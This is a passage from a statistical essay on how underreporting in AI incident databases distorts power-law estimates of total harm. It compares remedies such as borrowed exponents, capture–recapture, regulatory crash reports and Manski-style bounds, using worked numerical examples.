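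In the last row, lambda and mu are both so small that the chance of recording an event is almost exactly proportional to its size. That lowers the apparent exponent by one, so a true exponent of 3.0 looks like 2.0. The total is more than a hundred times the total under complete recording, and no realistic record of this length could be used to tell the two cases apart.

The choice between them would therefore depend on the priors. The largest total requires lambda and mu to be about one-fiftieth of the medians Gillespie chose for Native American losses, and alpha to be at the very top of his permitted range. His priors make that combination extremely unlikely, so the model would probably give a result nearer the second and third rows, with a total well below 90,000. Other priors could raise the total far above 90,000.

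His results for the American Indian Wars were much steadier because that record has a clear shortage of small battles. An AI incident database with no such shortage could appear complete under both methods.

Solar physicists face a related difficulty. According to *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, McIntosh and Charbonneau found that the assumed geometry of a burst strongly influences the exponent, so the exponents physicists estimate depend on the process of observation as well as on the sun.

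### Borrowing an exponent or splitting the record

One possible remedy is to take the exponent from a kind of harm with good records. If we knew that the true exponent was 2.5, we could use the difference of 0.5 from the estimate of 2.0 to work out how steeply reporting rises with size. We would still need to know where reporting becomes complete.

If we knew that the record included every event above 1,000, we could count those and extend the curve down to smaller events. On average this gives the correct total of 90,000, but a single record has about a 39% chance of containing no event that large, which leaves nothing to extend. With one such event the estimate is about 95,000, and with two it is 190,000. Starting from 100 would give a steadier count of about 14 events, but the record has fewer than half of the events in that range, so the estimate would be 41,000.

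A small error in the borrowed exponent also changes the total a lot. Calculated from the expected number of events above 1,000, the total is 33,000 with an exponent of 2.3 and 290,000 with an exponent of 2.7. Exponents differ by more than that between wars, and there is even less reason to expect robotaxi crashes and sexual deepfakes to share one. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues at the Federal Reserve were cautious about borrowing even within banking. Publicly reported losses outside the United States were about twice as large as American ones, and the economists thought that both data collection and the losses themselves might differ between countries, so they used only the American losses.

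Fitting each kind of harm separately would stop sudden accidents from setting the curve for diffuse harms, as they did in the example with 20 quiet events. It would not recover those events, because a separate record of them would contain only one entry. It also would not help when a power law fits the data perfectly but is misleading, because the same distortion can occur within a single kind of harm.

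Splitting the data can also reveal differences between groups that can't be explained from the data. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that the sizes of recorded losses varied a good deal between lines of business, but they could not tell whether the losses really differed or only the reporting did. If recorded chatbot harms have a lower exponent than recorded deepfake scams, that difference could likewise come from the harms themselves or only from how they are reported.

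The missing information has to come from outside the record. Guillen et al. got it from experts, who gave separate estimates for each category of loss. For AI harms, an analyst could define the categories as Mengesha et al. do, by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event harms them, and over what period.

### A second list and compulsory reports

A second list can reveal missing events without any assumption about a curve. If another group compiled its own list from the same 30,000 events, independently of the first and with the same reporting probability at each size, each list would have about 1,281 events between sizes 1 and 10, and about 62 of them would be on both. Capture–recapture would then estimate 26,700 events in that range, close to the actual 29,051, whereas Friedman's method would have found none missing.

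Suppose the second group reads the same newspapers. If the same hidden threshold determines whether an event reaches either list, both lists contain the same 1,281 events. Because the overlap is complete, the method again gives an estimate of zero missing events. Shared visibility is therefore at least as serious a problem for capture–recapture as it is for the curve.

Similar lists can look reassuringly consistent for this reason. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues used two commercial databases of American bank losses. In both, the median loss was $6 million and a quarter of the losses were above $17 million. The agreement suggests that both companies worked carefully, but because they drew on similar news sources, it isn't evidence that either found the losses banks kept quiet.

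A useful second list of AI harms would need to come from sources that don't depend on the news. For harms that are too diffuse or private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their clients' incidents in a shared database. The database could include failures that companies prefer not to publicise, but it would still miss harms that are uninsured or unnoticed.

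Compulsory reports can do more, because the law may require a report of every event above a known size. Suppose a regulator held reports of all 30 events above size 100 in the example. The news-based record has about 14 of them, so the regulator could tell that its reporting probability in this range is 46%. The exponent estimated from the 30 reports would be right on average, but its standard error would be about 0.3. Exponents of 2.2 and 2.8 would give totals of 45,000 and 269,000, so the regulator's list would reveal the error in the original estimate but wouldn't provide a precise total.

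Crash reports have allowed this kind of comparison for robotaxis, but few other AI harms have similar reports. Outside the European Union, California and New York, Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement, as of May 2026, to report AI incidents as such. Even a legal duty to report would not have led to prompt reports of the silent failures in Bajaj's study.

### Bounds instead of a single total

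Since we can't tell from the record how much is missing, another option is to report the full range of estimates consistent with it. The economist Charles Manski developed methods for calculating such bounds. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose applying them to databases such as AIID to find out whether failures of highly automated systems are more likely to cause harm than failures of systems that humans supervise closely. If the databases favour visible incidents, a difference in the records could be an artefact of reporting.

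Suppose a database has 100 failures of highly automated systems, 60 of which caused harm, and 100 failures of supervised systems, 20 of which did. The recorded rates of harm differ by 40 percentage points. If 20% of all failures in each group went unreported, the database holds the other 80%. For highly automated systems, the true share that caused harm is at least 48% (0.8 × 60%), if none of the unreported failures caused harm, and at most 68% (48% + 20%), if all of them did. For supervised systems, the range is 16% to 36%. The true difference is therefore between 12 points (48 − 36) and 52 points (68 − 16).

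| Share of failures unreported | Highly automated systems | Supervised systems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 20% | 48% to 68% | 16% to 36% | 12 to 52 points |
| 40% | 36% to 76% | 12% to 52% | −16 to 64 points |

With 20% unreported, automation is certainly associated with more harm, but above about 29% we can no longer be sure of the direction. AIID appears to lack at least 94% of federally reported robotaxi crashes, so we would learn almost nothing about AI incidents from bounds this cautious unless the database were much improved.

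Srivastava and Sah have not applied the idea to any data. They say the interval widens as the unreported share grows, but give no formula for it and no estimate of that share. They also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong an unknown third factor would have to be to explain away a difference. For the threefold difference in the example, that factor would have to make high automation and harm each at least 5.4 times as likely. The E-value addresses hidden causes but doesn't correct for incidents that never enter a database.

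Bounds on a total are wider still. The recorded harm is a lower bound, provided the entries are real, separate and not exaggerated. An upper bound requires limits on both the number of missing events and their severity. The 1,422 recorded events above have a total severity of 12,676. If as many as 10,000 events were missing, each with a severity of up to 1,000, the true total could be anything from 12,676 to about 10 million.

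We can narrow the range by making an assumption about reporting, as long as we state the assumption and vary it. Suppose people who know a field can give the lowest and highest plausible reporting probabilities for each size band. Dividing the recorded harm in each band by these probabilities and adding the results across bands gives a range for the total.

| Size | Recorded harm | Assumed reporting probability | Estimated harm |
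|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3,277 | 2% to 20% | 16,400 to 163,800 |
| 10 to 100 | 3,277 | 5% to 50% | 6,600 to 65,500 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3,277 | 20% to 100% | 3,300 to 16,400 |
| Over 1,000 | 2,846 | 50% to 100% | 2,800 to 5,700 |
| All | 12,676 | – | 29,000 to 251,000 |

The range includes the true total of 90,000 because each assumed range includes the true reporting probability. If the experts had believed that the record had at least half of the events in each of the two smallest bands, the highest total would have been about 35,000, far below the true one. But readers can see and dispute these assumptions more easily than a fitted exponent. The calculation also doesn't require a power law or a reporting probability that rises with size. It still can't cover a kind of harm with no recorded events, because there is no count to divide by the reporting probability.

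Some ranges are too wide to be worth publishing, and Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate if the plausible values differ by more than a factor of a hundred. They also calculate how uncertainty affects their conclusions about trends. For harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm, they assumed that each year's total could be half or double their estimate and that exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the trend had a 59% chance of being "mitigating", a 10% chance of being "escalating" and a 32% chance of being unclassifiable.

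Those factors are rough guesses. A factor of two looks too small for the totals, which depend heavily on OpenAI's test conversations. It may be too large for the trend, because Mengesha and colleagues vary the two years independently, and an error common to both years would cancel out.

Trout and colleagues tested their index of incidents per unit of use by removing sources one at a time. In 2025 the index stood at about 20% of its 2023 level, and removing any one source put it between 11% and 31%, so no single source is responsible for the fall. The test can't rule out a bias that all the sources share, such as fading interest in routine failures. But for such a bias to account for the entire fall, the share of incidents that the sources captured would have had to drop by about 80% in two years.
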